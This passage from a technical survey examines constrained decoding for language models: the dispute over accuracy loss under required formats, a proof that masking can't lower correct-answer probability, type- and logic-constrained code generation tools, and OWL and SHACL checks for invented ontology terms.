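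"Exactly $m + 1$ tokens" is a very simple constraint, and a finite automaton can enforce it. The calculation is difficult because a language model's next token can depend in a complicated way on everything before it. A hidden Markov model compresses the past into a fixed number of states, which makes an efficient exact calculation possible. Dang and colleagues rely on this when they use a hidden Markov model in place of the language model.

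The result concerns the worst case, so an approximation can still work well on a particular grammar. Some constraints are also easy. For example, a developer who needs the output to start with certain words can write them and let the model continue. Rejection sampling avoids the calculation, but it needs $2^m$ draws on average if the formula has a single solution.

### The dispute over the format tax

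The *format tax* is a model's accuracy in free text minus its accuracy in a required format. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) brought it to wide attention with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which reported that models reasoned significantly worse under format restrictions. They compared a provider's JSON mode, plain instructions to use a format, and a two-step procedure in which the model answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer. The two-step procedure scored almost the same as free text. Format restrictions sometimes improved accuracy on classification tasks. On a medical diagnosis test, the paper reports a large gain for Gemini 1.5 Flash in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited the possible answers.

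The company dottxt, which sells software for constrained decoding, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. It examines the task with the worst JSON results, in which a model takes the last letter of each of four names and joins them. The JSON prompt included an instruction to "use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, describe the fields or explain what the tool was. The free-text condition had clearer instructions and a second language model to extract the answers.

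Kurt reran the task on the same model, Llama-3-8B, using one JSON prompt for both the constrained and unconstrained runs. Accuracy was 77% with the constraint and 73% without it. The test has only 150 questions, so the difference is about six answers, which is weak evidence that constraints help. But the 77% score is hard to reconcile with the original result, in which JSON mode scored below 10%.

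Banerjee and colleagues (2025) gave a theoretical reason to expect some loss. According to the summary of their proof in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), if a grammar allows only a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning, the model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and it can go beyond that depth only by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. Banerjee and colleagues' method, CRANE, adds grammar rules that leave space for such steps.

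### The same prompt with and without a mask

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models, six open-weight and four available only through an interface, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. In the key comparison, they gave a model the same prompt with and without a mask, so any difference had to come from the mask.

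The six open models, three reasoning tasks and four formats give 72 combinations. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 39 of them under at least one condition. The prompt alone caused a loss in 36 of the 39, and the loss appeared only with the mask in the other three. Adding a description of the grammar or worked examples to the prompt didn't eliminate the losses.

The mask also raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% without making the answers more accurate. If broken formatting had caused the lost accuracy, fixing it should have recovered some of it. Accuracy did vary with output length. The structured answers were shorter than the free ones by a median of 162 tokens, and right answers most often became wrong where the format had shortened or lengthened the output most.

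Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, did as well or slightly better on average when prompted to use a format. The older GPT-5-nano lost about five points. Among the newer models, only GPT-5.4-nano did much worse under a mask, and only for formats other than JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points with an XML mask, but by less than three with the same prompts and no mask. Under the mask, it often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered only JSON.

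A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on 200 grade-school mathematics problems and found that enforcing the output format lowered accuracy more than asking for it in the prompt did. The table compares these results with the averages for the open models in Lee and colleagues' study.

| Models tested | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
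|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Most of the contrast comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell 25 points with the mask on. Verma doesn't report what the model wrote, so the cause is unknown. The result is a good reason to test the particular model and schema before turning enforcement on, but Lee and colleagues' much broader comparison is better evidence of the usual effect.

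Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. In Verma's test, a request for JSON raised its score by four points, but its score fell by nine points on Lee and colleagues' competition mathematics. Verma's problems were easier, so the model may have been able to solve them and handle the format at the same time.

### Hard problems, long schemas and token limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the tax depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the model can do. Fan tested four closed models with prompts that asked for JSON, but without grammar masks, so the results concern only the request. On grade-school problems no format made a significant difference. On the hardest level of a competition mathematics set, a long schema with fields for known values, approach, steps and verification had very different effects:

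| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose prompt asked for the same analysis as the schema, but in ordinary text. In the two weaker models, asking for that analysis accounts for some of the loss, and the rest comes from the format.

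Haiku's 36-point drop happened mostly because the model ran out of tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON answers were cut off. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy recovered to 84%, less than five points below free reasoning. In a first run by Verma, the token limit lowered the free-text score instead. Qwen3-8B scored only 27%, compared with its usual 92% or so, because a long reasoning mode was switched on and the model hit the limit before it reached an answer. Truncation doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's drop, since none of its answers were cut off and a higher limit barely helped. Fan suggests that producing the structure competes with the mathematics for the model's capacity.

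The design of the schema also affects accuracy. With a short schema that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90%, and GPT-4o did about as well as in free text. With only an answer field, GPT-4o fell from 56% to 17%. When a setting forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with only a function call, it wrote no reasoning and scored 10%.

Fan also found that Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, lost five points on the AIME, a harder competition. The loss is seven problems out of 133, which is not statistically significant. A real loss would suggest that recent closed models seem unaffected only because the tests are too easy for them. The claim that Sonnet is unaffected is also less certain, because a later rerun with the long schema gave 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes this drop to changes on the provider's side, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable.

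*The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that very small models can give wrong answers in output that fits the schema. A model with fewer than three billion parameters may need to write out partial sums, and a schema designed for other software can lack a natural place for them.

### When masking can't hurt

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared masked and unmasked decoding with matched prompts and output formats. The study used eleven open models, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. Masked decoding almost always did as well or better across mathematics and last-letter tasks.

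They distinguish between enforcing a format and ruling out answers that the task makes impossible. For the last-letter task with four names, the second kind of constraint requires exactly four letters. Its largest gain was 17.4 points, which raised Llama3-8B from 53.6% to 71.0%. Enforcing the format alone added nothing in that case. Some of the corrections only tidied the answer, such as by changing "h e n e" to "hene", which ordinary code could do. Others needed the model, as when it had listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the constraint led it to write "oyaa".

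Some other gains come from strict scoring. Masking raised Gemma2-9B's score on grade-school problems in JSON from 0% to 86.7% because almost none of its unmasked output parsed. A correct record counted as a failure if the model put it inside a code block, as chat models often do.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, masking can't lower the chance of the right answer. Fix the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $r$ that the model has already written, and let the right answer $y^*$ consist of $T$ tokens. At each step on the way to $y^*$, let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the mask allows. The mask divides the probability of every allowed token by $Z_t$. If it allows all the tokens of $y^*$, then

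$$p_{\text{mask}}(y^* \mid x, r) = \frac{p(y^* \mid x, r)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge p(y^* \mid x, r)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than one. If the mask removes any token with positive probability along this path, the right answer becomes strictly more likely. The conclusion also holds when the decoder always takes the likeliest token. If every token of the right answer was the model's first choice before masking, it remains the first choice afterwards.

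The proof assumes that the constraint allows every correct output. Nguyen and colleagues call this "soundness", but for checkers it is usually called completeness. The factory grammar that allowed only registered pumps would violate this assumption when the notes mention a new pump, P9. A grammar for plain JSON would also violate it if the scorer accepted JSON inside a code block as well, because the grammar would exclude some outputs that count as correct.

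The proof also treats the reasoning as fixed. If the model reasons under the mask, the constraint may exclude good lines of reasoning, bad ones, or both, so it could make the answers better or worse overall. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped on mathematics but reduced one model's accuracy on AIME problems by 6.6%.

The small masking loss in Lee and colleagues' experiment is consistent with the proof, because their models reasoned inside the structured output. The researchers also tried to recover answers from outputs that didn't parse, so a model could be right without following the grammar. Verma's 25-point loss is too large to be noise, so either that experiment must also have broken one of the proof's assumptions, or the mask must have led the model to run out of tokens.

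The proof may seem to conflict with the date example, in which masking produced so many wrong dates. The full set of outcomes shows that it doesn't:

| Method | Correct date | Valid but wrong date | Invalid date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10% | 0.9% | 89.1% |
| Masking | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| True conditioning | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Masking gives the correct date exactly as often as a single unmasked attempt, which is the baseline used in the proof. The model puts no probability on forbidden tokens along the path that starts with `2026`, so every $Z_t$ there equals one. But masking does far worse than true conditioning, which rejection sampling achieves in about nine attempts. Masking also turns nearly all the invalid dates, which a parser would have caught, into wrong dates that pass the parser.

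### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Most of these studies recommend letting the model reason in free text and applying the format only to the answer. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls to the model, one to solve the problem and one to convert the result. Accuracy was significantly higher than with a single structured call in 42 of their 72 combinations and lower in two. The two calls used roughly twice as many tokens.

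Turning on a model's built-in reasoning mode, which produces a hidden draft before the visible answer, helped more on average but less reliably. It raised accuracy significantly in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11. Neither method fully restored the quality of writing in LaTeX, and the reasoning mode sometimes made it worse. In Fan's experiment, a prompt to think first and format afterwards recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

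Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) published a method in January that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the decoder then switches the mask on. In their October tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens to each answer. Llama3-8B scored 2% on the last-letter task when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71% when it reasoned freely first, with constraints in both cases. Stronger models gained less from reasoning freely first, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better on that task when it reasoned inside JSON.

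Free reasoning can also reduce the distortion that masking causes. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures how far a mask shifts the model's choice at each step by $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. After `12` in the date example, $\alpha$ is 0.01. Even with a fixed grammar and model, $\alpha$ depends on the text the model has already written. If the model first writes a draft that says "in year-month-day form, this is 2026-12-05", it will probably start the date field with `2026`, and the mask will remove little probability.

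The model can still make a mistake when it copies the answer into the required format. Tam and colleagues saw this occasionally with Llama 3 8B. Constraining the final answer can prevent some of these mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues gave an extraction model the same written reasoning with and without constraints on its output. On the last-letter task, the constraints raised accuracy by about three to six points for all six models whose reasoning they tested.

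## Can types and program meaning be enforced while the model writes?

A program can follow its language's grammar and still fail to compile, for example because it uses a variable it never declared. Completion engines can enforce some rules beyond grammar, but the more complex the rules are, the harder it is to decide whether unfinished text can still become valid.

### What a context-free grammar can't express

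The grammars described so far are *context-free*, which means that each rule applies the same way wherever its symbol appears. Suppose the factory's engineer wants one file that lists the equipment, under names of any length, and then the connections. A context-free grammar can require every connection to contain two names, but it can't require those names to come from the equipment list, because its rule for a name is the same throughout the file. For the same reason, it can't require a program to use only the variables it has declared.

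A stack can track nesting, but it isn't enough to enforce context-sensitive rules. In *SEM-CTRL*, Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2026) use the standard example of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order. A pushdown automaton can add a marker to its stack for each a and remove one for each b, but the stack is then empty and holds no record of how many c's should follow. They asked Llama 70B, without constraints, for strings in this language and two similar ones. Its outputs obeyed the context-free part of the rules 99% of the time, but all of the rules only 39%.

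Code shows a similar pattern. Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. About 94% of the compilation errors were failed type checks, and the rest were syntax errors.

### Following types through an unfinished program

Mündler and colleagues compare five ways to continue the earlier example, the program that breaks off at `parseInt(num`:

| Continuation | Effect | Grammar | Type constraint |
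|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Ends the statement inside an open bracket | Rejects | Rejects |
| `ber` | Makes the name `number`, which the program never declared | Allows | Rejects |
| `()` | Calls a number as if it were a function | Allows | Rejects |
| `, 10)` | Passes a number where `parseInt` needs text | Allows | Rejects |
| `.toString()` | Converts the number to text | Allows | Allows |

CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` without the constraint and `.toString()` with it.

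Their completion engine is a *prefix automaton*. Each state records the position in the syntax, the names declared so far with their types, and the type the current expression must have. The engine creates states as it reads, because the number of possible declarations is unlimited. It can also be in several states at once. For example, if `x` is a number and `xy` is text, then after the character `x` the expression could still have either type.

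A prefix automaton is one in which every reachable state has a path to an accepting state. If at least one state remains after a new token, the program can still be completed.

To maintain this property, the engine has to drop any state whose expression can no longer reach the required type. This is a version of *type inhabitation*, the problem of whether any expression of a given type can be built from the available names and operations. The engine searches a graph in which the points are types and the arrows are operations. For `num`, the search runs as follows:

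1. It starts at `number`, the type of `num`. The goal is `string`, the type of text.
2. The member `toString` leads from `number` to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns text.
3. Calling that function leads to `string`, so the search succeeds and the engine allows `num` to continue with a dot.

The graph can be infinite. In TypeScript, a function `f` has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns `f`. That function has its own `valueOf`, and so on, with a more complicated type each time. To make sure the search ends, the engine skips types more complicated than both the starting type and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type it hasn't visited yet. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, because the search never reports a route that doesn't exist but can miss one that does.

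The incompleteness that matters more in practice comes from TypeScript features that the engine doesn't support, including user-defined classes and types, most library imports, and calls to functions defined later in the file. The engine also requires type annotations in some places where TypeScript makes them optional. Mündler and colleagues wrote about 11,000 lines of code for it, whereas the official compiler has more than 427,000.

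### Fewer compilation errors, but few more correct programs

The main tests used two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When models wrote programs from descriptions, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Eliminating every syntax error would have reduced compilation errors by only 9% and 5%.

The number of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% in relative terms when models wrote programs and 5.0% when they translated them from Python. The gain was 37% when models had to repair programs that didn't compile, because all of those programs started with the kind of error the constraint targets.

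The results for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, show which outcomes improved. It attempted each of 159 HumanEval problems four times, for a total of 636 attempts. The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | No constraint | Type constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't compile | 103 | 44 |
| Compiled but failed the tests | 348 | 400 |
| Passed the tests | 185 | 192 |

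The constraint prevented compilation errors in 59 programs, but only about seven of them were correct. Most of the model's mistakes were not type errors. With stronger models, the constraint prevented compilation errors in fewer programs, but a larger share of those programs worked. For Gemma 2 27B, 17 of 26 passed the tests.

One of the rescued programs was meant to find the largest divisor of a number. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a suitable loop but returned nothing if the loop found no divisor, which breaks the rule that every path must return a number. The constraint forced the model to add another statement, and it wrote `return 1`. The type rules would also have accepted a wrong answer such as `return 7`. Ruling out wrong answers requires specifying what the program should compute, as in proofs of correctness.

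Type constraints increased the median time per program by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The increase was moderate because the engine tests only the tokens it draws, and for Gemma 2 2B the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. When Mündler and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary at each step instead, no program finished within five minutes.

### When the constraint makes programs worse

The procedure behind these results favors the constrained method. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write without constraints, kept every program that compiled, and regenerated only the failures with the constraint on. This makes up for the missing TypeScript features, but it can't show whether the constraint would have harmed programs that already compiled. The constrained method also got a second attempt that the unconstrained model didn't, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

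*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tool on the same six models with the constraint on from the start, using ten runs at each of three randomness settings. The models passed more tests without the constraint in all but two comparisons, and in those two the difference was not significant. At the lowest randomness setting on HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

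Biagiola and colleagues blame the tool's incompleteness. For example, a model may call a helper function before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the tool doesn't. The mask then pushes the model into text it would rarely write, and the model may never recover. Mündler and colleagues had also seen this happen when the constraint stopped CodeLlama 34B from using `.sort` on a number. The model wrote `.toString` instead, then kept adding calls until it ran out of tokens. In the new tests, 2% to 12% of constrained attempts hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, compared with almost none of the unconstrained ones.

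Those limits stopped only 3.5% of Qwen's constrained attempts in the comparison above, so most of the ten-point gap must come from programs that finished but were wrong or didn't compile. A few finished programs were invalid, making up 0.69% of all cases. The soundness proof covers a simplified core language, not the full TypeScript implementation.

The loss is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues that masking can't reduce the chance of a right answer, because that proof assumes a complete constraint, meaning one that allows every correct output. Biagiola and colleagues tested the effect of completeness by varying it in a syntax constraint. With the complete version, constrained models beat unconstrained ones, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete versions cut performance by up to 97%. Training the models further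 to fit an incomplete constraint recovered part of the loss.

The evidence so far favors turning on a type constraint only after a program fails to compile. The constraint also can't help a strong model much on problems this simple, since about 98% of Qwen's programs compiled without it.

### ChopChop: pruning the set of possible programs

An engine built for TypeScript's type rules can't enforce anything else. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general tool. A developer supplies a grammar and one or more *pruners*, functions that take a set of programs and discard those that break a rule.

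Their introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose the model has written `1+2` and its likeliest next tokens are `+` and `2`. For each candidate, ChopChop does the following:

1. It lists the ways to read the text. In `1+22`, the 22 may be a finished number or the start of a longer one. In `1+2+`, the 2 is finished.
2. It describes every program that could begin this way. There are infinitely many, but the description stays finite because parts of it can refer back to themselves.
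3. It applies the pruners, which discard programs that contain an even number or have an odd total.
4. It checks whether any program is left.

Nothing is left for `1+2+`, so ChopChop rejects the plus sign. It allows the second 2 because the model could still write `1+221`.

Nagy and colleagues used the tool for two purposes. In the first, a model had to rewrite a formula as an equivalent one, with equivalence defined by a list of algebraic rules such as $x + y = y + x$. Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters each tried ten tasks at five randomness settings, for 150 runs in total. With a prompt that asked the models to mark off their code, 26 runs succeeded without constraints, 39 with a grammar and 124 with the equivalence constraint. The grammar alone was easy to satisfy by accident. For example, an English sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version" was valid under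 the grammar as a series of function calls.

The second use was type safety in TypeScript, tested on 72 tasks that needed only the features ChopChop supports. Over 1,080 runs, 72% of programs compiled without constraints, 60% with a grammar alone, 86% with ChopChop's type rules and 96% with an older tool by Mündler and colleagues. The grammar lowered the success rate because it covered only part of TypeScript, and models often used other features. Mündler and colleagues' tool did best because it supports more of the language. These percentages include programs that compile but don't do what the task asks.

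ChopChop's type pruner errs in the opposite direction from the older tool. It *over-approximates*, keeping every well-typed program in its fragment and possibly some ill-typed ones. A final check on the finished program catches these, so the output is still sound.

Even an exact engine can let a model reach a point it doesn't recover from. In one example from Nagy and colleagues, a model constrained only by a grammar declared `divisors` as a constant and later tried to decrement it. A type constraint would have blocked the decrement but not the declaration, because many valid programs contain that declaration. When a model is blocked like this, it tends to fill the rest of the program with blank space, comments or pointless arithmetic.

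ChopChop added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token when CodeLlama-13B wrote TypeScript. The model alone took about 81 milliseconds per token, so generation took more than twice as long with ChopChop.

### SEM-CTRL: logical rules and a search for the goal

Albinhassan and colleagues use *answer set grammars*, which attach logical rules to the rules of an ordinary grammar. For the strings of a's, b's and c's, the logical rules count each letter, and a top-level rule rejects the string if the counts differ. A logic solver checks the rules before each token.

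SEM-CTRL's largest test is Blocksworld, a set of puzzles in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The rules allow an action only when it is possible, so the hand can't pick up a block while it holds another. A plan can follow all the rules without making progress toward the goal, for example by repeatedly picking up and putting down the same block. SEM-CTRL therefore adds a tree search, which tries many legal plans, scores each by its distance from the goal, and spends more effort on promising beginnings.

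A comparison on 50 puzzles separates the two parts:

| Method | Llama 1B, legal plans | Llama 1B, solved | Llama 70B, legal plans | Llama 70B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Logical rules | 100% | 6% | 100% | 40% |
| Grammar and search | 66% | 38% | 92% | 62% |
| Logical rules and search | 100% | 76% | 100% | 98% |

The logical rules made every plan legal, but the small model still solved only three of the 50 puzzles until it could search. On the full set of 600, Llama 70B with SEM-CTRL solved 96.8%, about the same as OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini at 98.5%. The comparison is uneven because SEM-CTRL had the exact rules and a score for every plan, while o4-mini had only a prompt. A conventional planning program can also solve such puzzles without a language model.

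With Llama 70B, checking the rules added an average of 36 seconds to the model's running time per Blocksworld puzzle and 123 seconds per string in the letter languages. In the worst case, checking time grows exponentially.

### AGDecode: a solver that follows the values of variables

Types can't show that a number is never zero. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, enforce three safety rules for programs in the language C. A program must not follow a null pointer (an address that leads nowhere), divide by zero, or read a variable before giving it a value. Their example is this unfinished function:

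```
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

`malloc` returns a null pointer if it cannot allocate memory, and `num` might be zero. Later code cannot fix either fault, so the engine should block `*x` and the division unless earlier code has ruled these cases out.

AGDecode translates the unfinished program into logical conditions and sends them to Z3, a widely used solver. Z3 tries to determine whether the program can be completed so that no run breaks the rules. It can return yes or no, or run out of time.

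Maghera and colleagues tried the method on 77 programming problems with CodeLlama-13B and limited each Z3 query to five seconds. Between 22% and 25% of the queries timed out. Rejecting a token took a median of one or two milliseconds, while approving one took between one and two seconds. They report these times and some worked examples, but not how many programs were finished, safe or correct, so the experiment shows only that the approach can run.

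The solver's speed depended more on where the text broke off than on how long it was. If the text stops after `i` in an array index, the index could be complete, or it could continue as `i + 1` or a longer name, and the solver has to account for every possibility. Once the statement is complete, the query is often easy to solve.

Some rejections also came too late to be useful. If the engine rejects `arr[0]`, the decoder can return to `arr` and let the model write a test such as `arr == NULL`. If the engine rejects `*arr`, returning to `*` doesn't help, because the model still has to name a pointer that is safe to follow. Nearly all attempts to continue from `*` failed.

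### Judging a program before it exists

Nagy and colleagues note that it is undecidable in general whether an unfinished program has a valid ending, even when finished programs are easy to check.

Suppose a model has to write a polynomial equation with integer coefficients, followed by integers that solve it. A checker only has to substitute the integers into the equation, but a completion engine has to decide whether a solution exists as soon as the equation is finished. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide this for every such equation.

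Engines for rich rules therefore have to approximate, and each way of doing so changes the guarantee.

| Choice | Example | Is a finished output valid? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the language or cut the search short | Mündler and colleagues | Yes | Some valid programs become impossible to write |
| Allow doubtful text and check the finished program | Nagy and colleagues, type rules | Yes | The model can reach a dead end and return nothing |
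| Reject a token when the solver times out | Maghera and colleagues, conservative mode | Yes | Slow queries block valid tokens |
| Accept a token when the solver times out | Maghera and colleagues, speculative mode | Only if a later query approves the whole text | An error can surface many tokens later |

An engine that allows doubtful text can't guarantee, as an exact engine does, that the decoder never gets stuck. The soundness of the output then depends entirely on the final check. Even a constraint that allowed everything would produce equally sound output, but more of the model's attempts would fail that check.

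A time limit also makes the engine less predictable. A query that takes six seconds on one computer might take four on another, so the same program could pass on one and fail on the other.

Maghera and colleagues ran all their tests in speculative mode, in which the decoder can accept tokens without an answer to a query. A later query covers the whole text, so an approval also covers those tokens. But if the later query fails, any of them could be at fault, and the software could not go back and replace them. The researchers suggest checking at the ends of statements, where queries are easier, and returning to an earlier point when a check fails.

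## What errors can a typed ontology rule out?

The factory's type rule and inventory each caught a bad record. An ontology can easily include both, but rules in OWL, the best-known ontology language, are designed to derive new facts rather than to test data. Engineers who want to check a model's output often add a second language, SHACL. In ordinary use, neither language catches a term that the model has made up.

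### What an ontology contains

OWL and SHACL work on *triples*. A triple has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "P1 supplies T1". A set of triples forms a graph, with things as points and relations as arrows. Every thing, class and relation has an identifier that looks like a web address. Engineers shorten these identifiers with a prefix, as in `ex:Pump`. If two databases use the same identifier, it refers to the same thing in both.

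| Kind of statement | Factory example |
|---|---|
| Class membership | P1 and P2 are Pumps, and T1 is a Tank |
| Subclass | Every CentrifugalPump is a Pump |
| Domain | Whatever supplies something is a Pump |
| Range | Whatever something supplies is a Tank |
| Disjointness | Nothing is both a Pump and a Tank |
| Cardinality | Every Tank has exactly one supplier |

### OWL infers what is missing

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, makes the *open-world assumption*. It treats the data as incomplete, so a fact that nobody has recorded may still be true (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025, *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies*). A *reasoner*, a program that works out what follows from the data and the ontology, therefore uses a domain rule to infer missing facts.

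From "T1 supplies P1", a reasoner infers that T1 is a Pump and P1 is a Tank. The inventory already lists T1 as a Tank, so T1 is now both. The reasoner reports a contradiction only if the ontology also states that Pump and Tank are disjoint. Without that statement, it concludes that some things are both.

The OWL reasoner infers from "P9 supplies T1" that P9 is a Pump, even though P9 is not in the inventory. The engineer could add a statement that P1 and P2 are the only pumps, but OWL lets one thing have several names, so the reasoner would conclude that P9 is another name for P1 or P2.

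Cardinality rules work the same way. If every tank has exactly one supplier, and the data contains both "P1 supplies T1" and "P2 supplies T1", the reasoner infers that P1 and P2 are the same pump. It finds a contradiction only if the engineer has stated that the two pumps are different. A tank with no recorded supplier also satisfies the rule, because it may have a supplier that the data doesn't include.

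### SHACL tests what is there

The W3C, the standards body for the web, published SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, in 2017. It makes the *closed-world assumption*, which treats the data as complete. A SHACL *shape* has a target, which selects the items to examine, and a list of constraints on them. This shape covers the factory:

```
ex:SupplierShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetSubjectsOf ex:supplies ;
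  sh:class ex:Pump ;
  sh:in ( ex:P1 ex:P2 ) ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:supplies ; sh:class ex:Tank ] .
```

The second line selects everything that supplies something. The next two lines require each selected item to be a Pump and to appear in the inventory, and the last requires whatever it supplies to be a Tank. The engineer loads each candidate with the inventory and its types, then runs a reasoner or a validator.

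| Candidate | OWL reasoner | SHACL validator |
|---|---|---|
| T1 supplies P1 | Finds a contradiction only if Pump and Tank are disjoint | Rejects it, because the data doesn't list T1 as a Pump or P1 as a Tank |
| P9 supplies T1 | Infers a new pump | Rejects it, because P9 has no type and isn't in the inventory |
| P2 supplies T1 | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| P1 supplies T1 | Accepts it | Accepts it |

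The broken record isn't a triple, so neither program can load it. If the model also writes "P9 is a Pump", P9 would pass the class constraint, and only the inventory list would reject it.

The errors a shape can catch also depend on its target. Many shapes, including the main example in the standard, target the members of a class. A shape that targeted Pumps and required them to supply Tanks would miss "T1 supplies P1", because T1 is a Tank and the validator would never examine it.

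Running the reasoner before the validator can hide errors. The reasoner adds the inferred fact that T1 is a Pump, and the class constraint then passes. Declaring Pump and Tank disjoint and checking for contradictions first avoids this problem.

Skipping inference can cause false alarms instead. In an example from Oudshoorn and colleagues, a database records that Linda has a pet bird, an ontology states that all pet birds are pets, and a shape requires pet owners to have a pet. SHACL alone rejects Linda because the database doesn't directly record that she has a pet. Their method rewrites the shapes so that an ordinary validator takes the ontology into account. They also prove that validation with an ontology can take exponential time in the size of the rules, even when the ontology is very simple. With fixed rules, the time grows only polynomially with the amount of data.

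### Terms that don't exist

Suppose the model writes "P1 feeds T1", using a relation `ex:feeds` that the ontology doesn't contain. A reasoner has no rule about `ex:feeds`, so it infers nothing. The SHACL shape targets only things that supply something, so the validator skips P1 and reports that the data conforms.

A *term-existence check* closes this gap. It looks up every relation and class from the output in the ontology. If a term's identifier has the ontology's own prefix but the ontology doesn't declare it, the check rejects the output. It ignores the identifiers of individual things, so it would accept P9. It would also accept "T1 supplies P1", which misuses a real relation.

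Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole* reports a developer's test of their own existence check. For each of three public vocabularies, the developer built 100 clean graphs and 100 copies with one or two invented terms, such as `schema:priceBracket` for the real `schema:priceRange`. Ordinary SHACL shapes passed all 300 altered copies, which contained 418 invented terms in total. The existence check rejected all 300 and none of the clean graphs. "Open-world" in the title refers to the fact that a SHACL validator ignores terms that no shape mentions. This is consistent with Oudshoorn and colleagues calling SHACL closed-world, because they mean that it treats missing facts as false.

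The test's design almost guarantees the perfect score. The developer confirmed that each invented term was absent from its vocabulary, which is what the check looks for, and the clean graphs used only declared terms. The test therefore shows that the software works, but not how often models invent terms or how often real data uses terms that its ontology lacks. The script and data are in the open-ontologies repository on GitHub. Glama's *Open Ontologies*, a catalogue page for the software, lists the repository under the account fabio-rovai. Tesseract Academy also sells ontology services that include the check.

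Another of the developer's articles, Tesseract Academy's *The missing box*, reports that the invented-term rate of a model writing data for IES4, a British information standard, fell from 0.937 to 0.010 after fine-tuning. On unfamiliar scenarios, the fine-tuned model still produced plausible but wrong spellings.

SHACL also has *closed shapes*, which reject any property that isn't on a list. The developer argues that they wouldn't solve the problem, but didn't test them. Under the definition in W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a draft of the next version, they would have caught every invented property on an item that a closed shape targets. They would not have caught invented classes, because a class is a value of the type property, and closing a shape restricts only which properties an item can have. The published results don't separate classes from properties, so it is unclear how many of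 the 418 terms closed shapes would have caught.

The core of SHACL can express the existence check for items that have a type, although Tesseract Academy's *SHACL validates shapes, not vocabulary* claims that it can't. A shape can target everything with a type, allow only listed properties, and use `sh:in` to allow only listed classes. For schema.org, one of the three vocabularies, a script could generate the lists of 1,521 properties and 933 classes. The lists would also need every legitimate term from other vocabularies. A separate lookup is simpler, and it covers items without a type.

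### Putting the ontology in the prompt

The easiest way to give a model an ontology is to paste it into the prompt. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, had seven models answer questions about UniProt, a large protein database, by writing queries. They compared UniProt's published ontology with one they derived automatically from patterns in the data.

| Model | No ontology | Published ontology | Ontology from the data |
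|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% |

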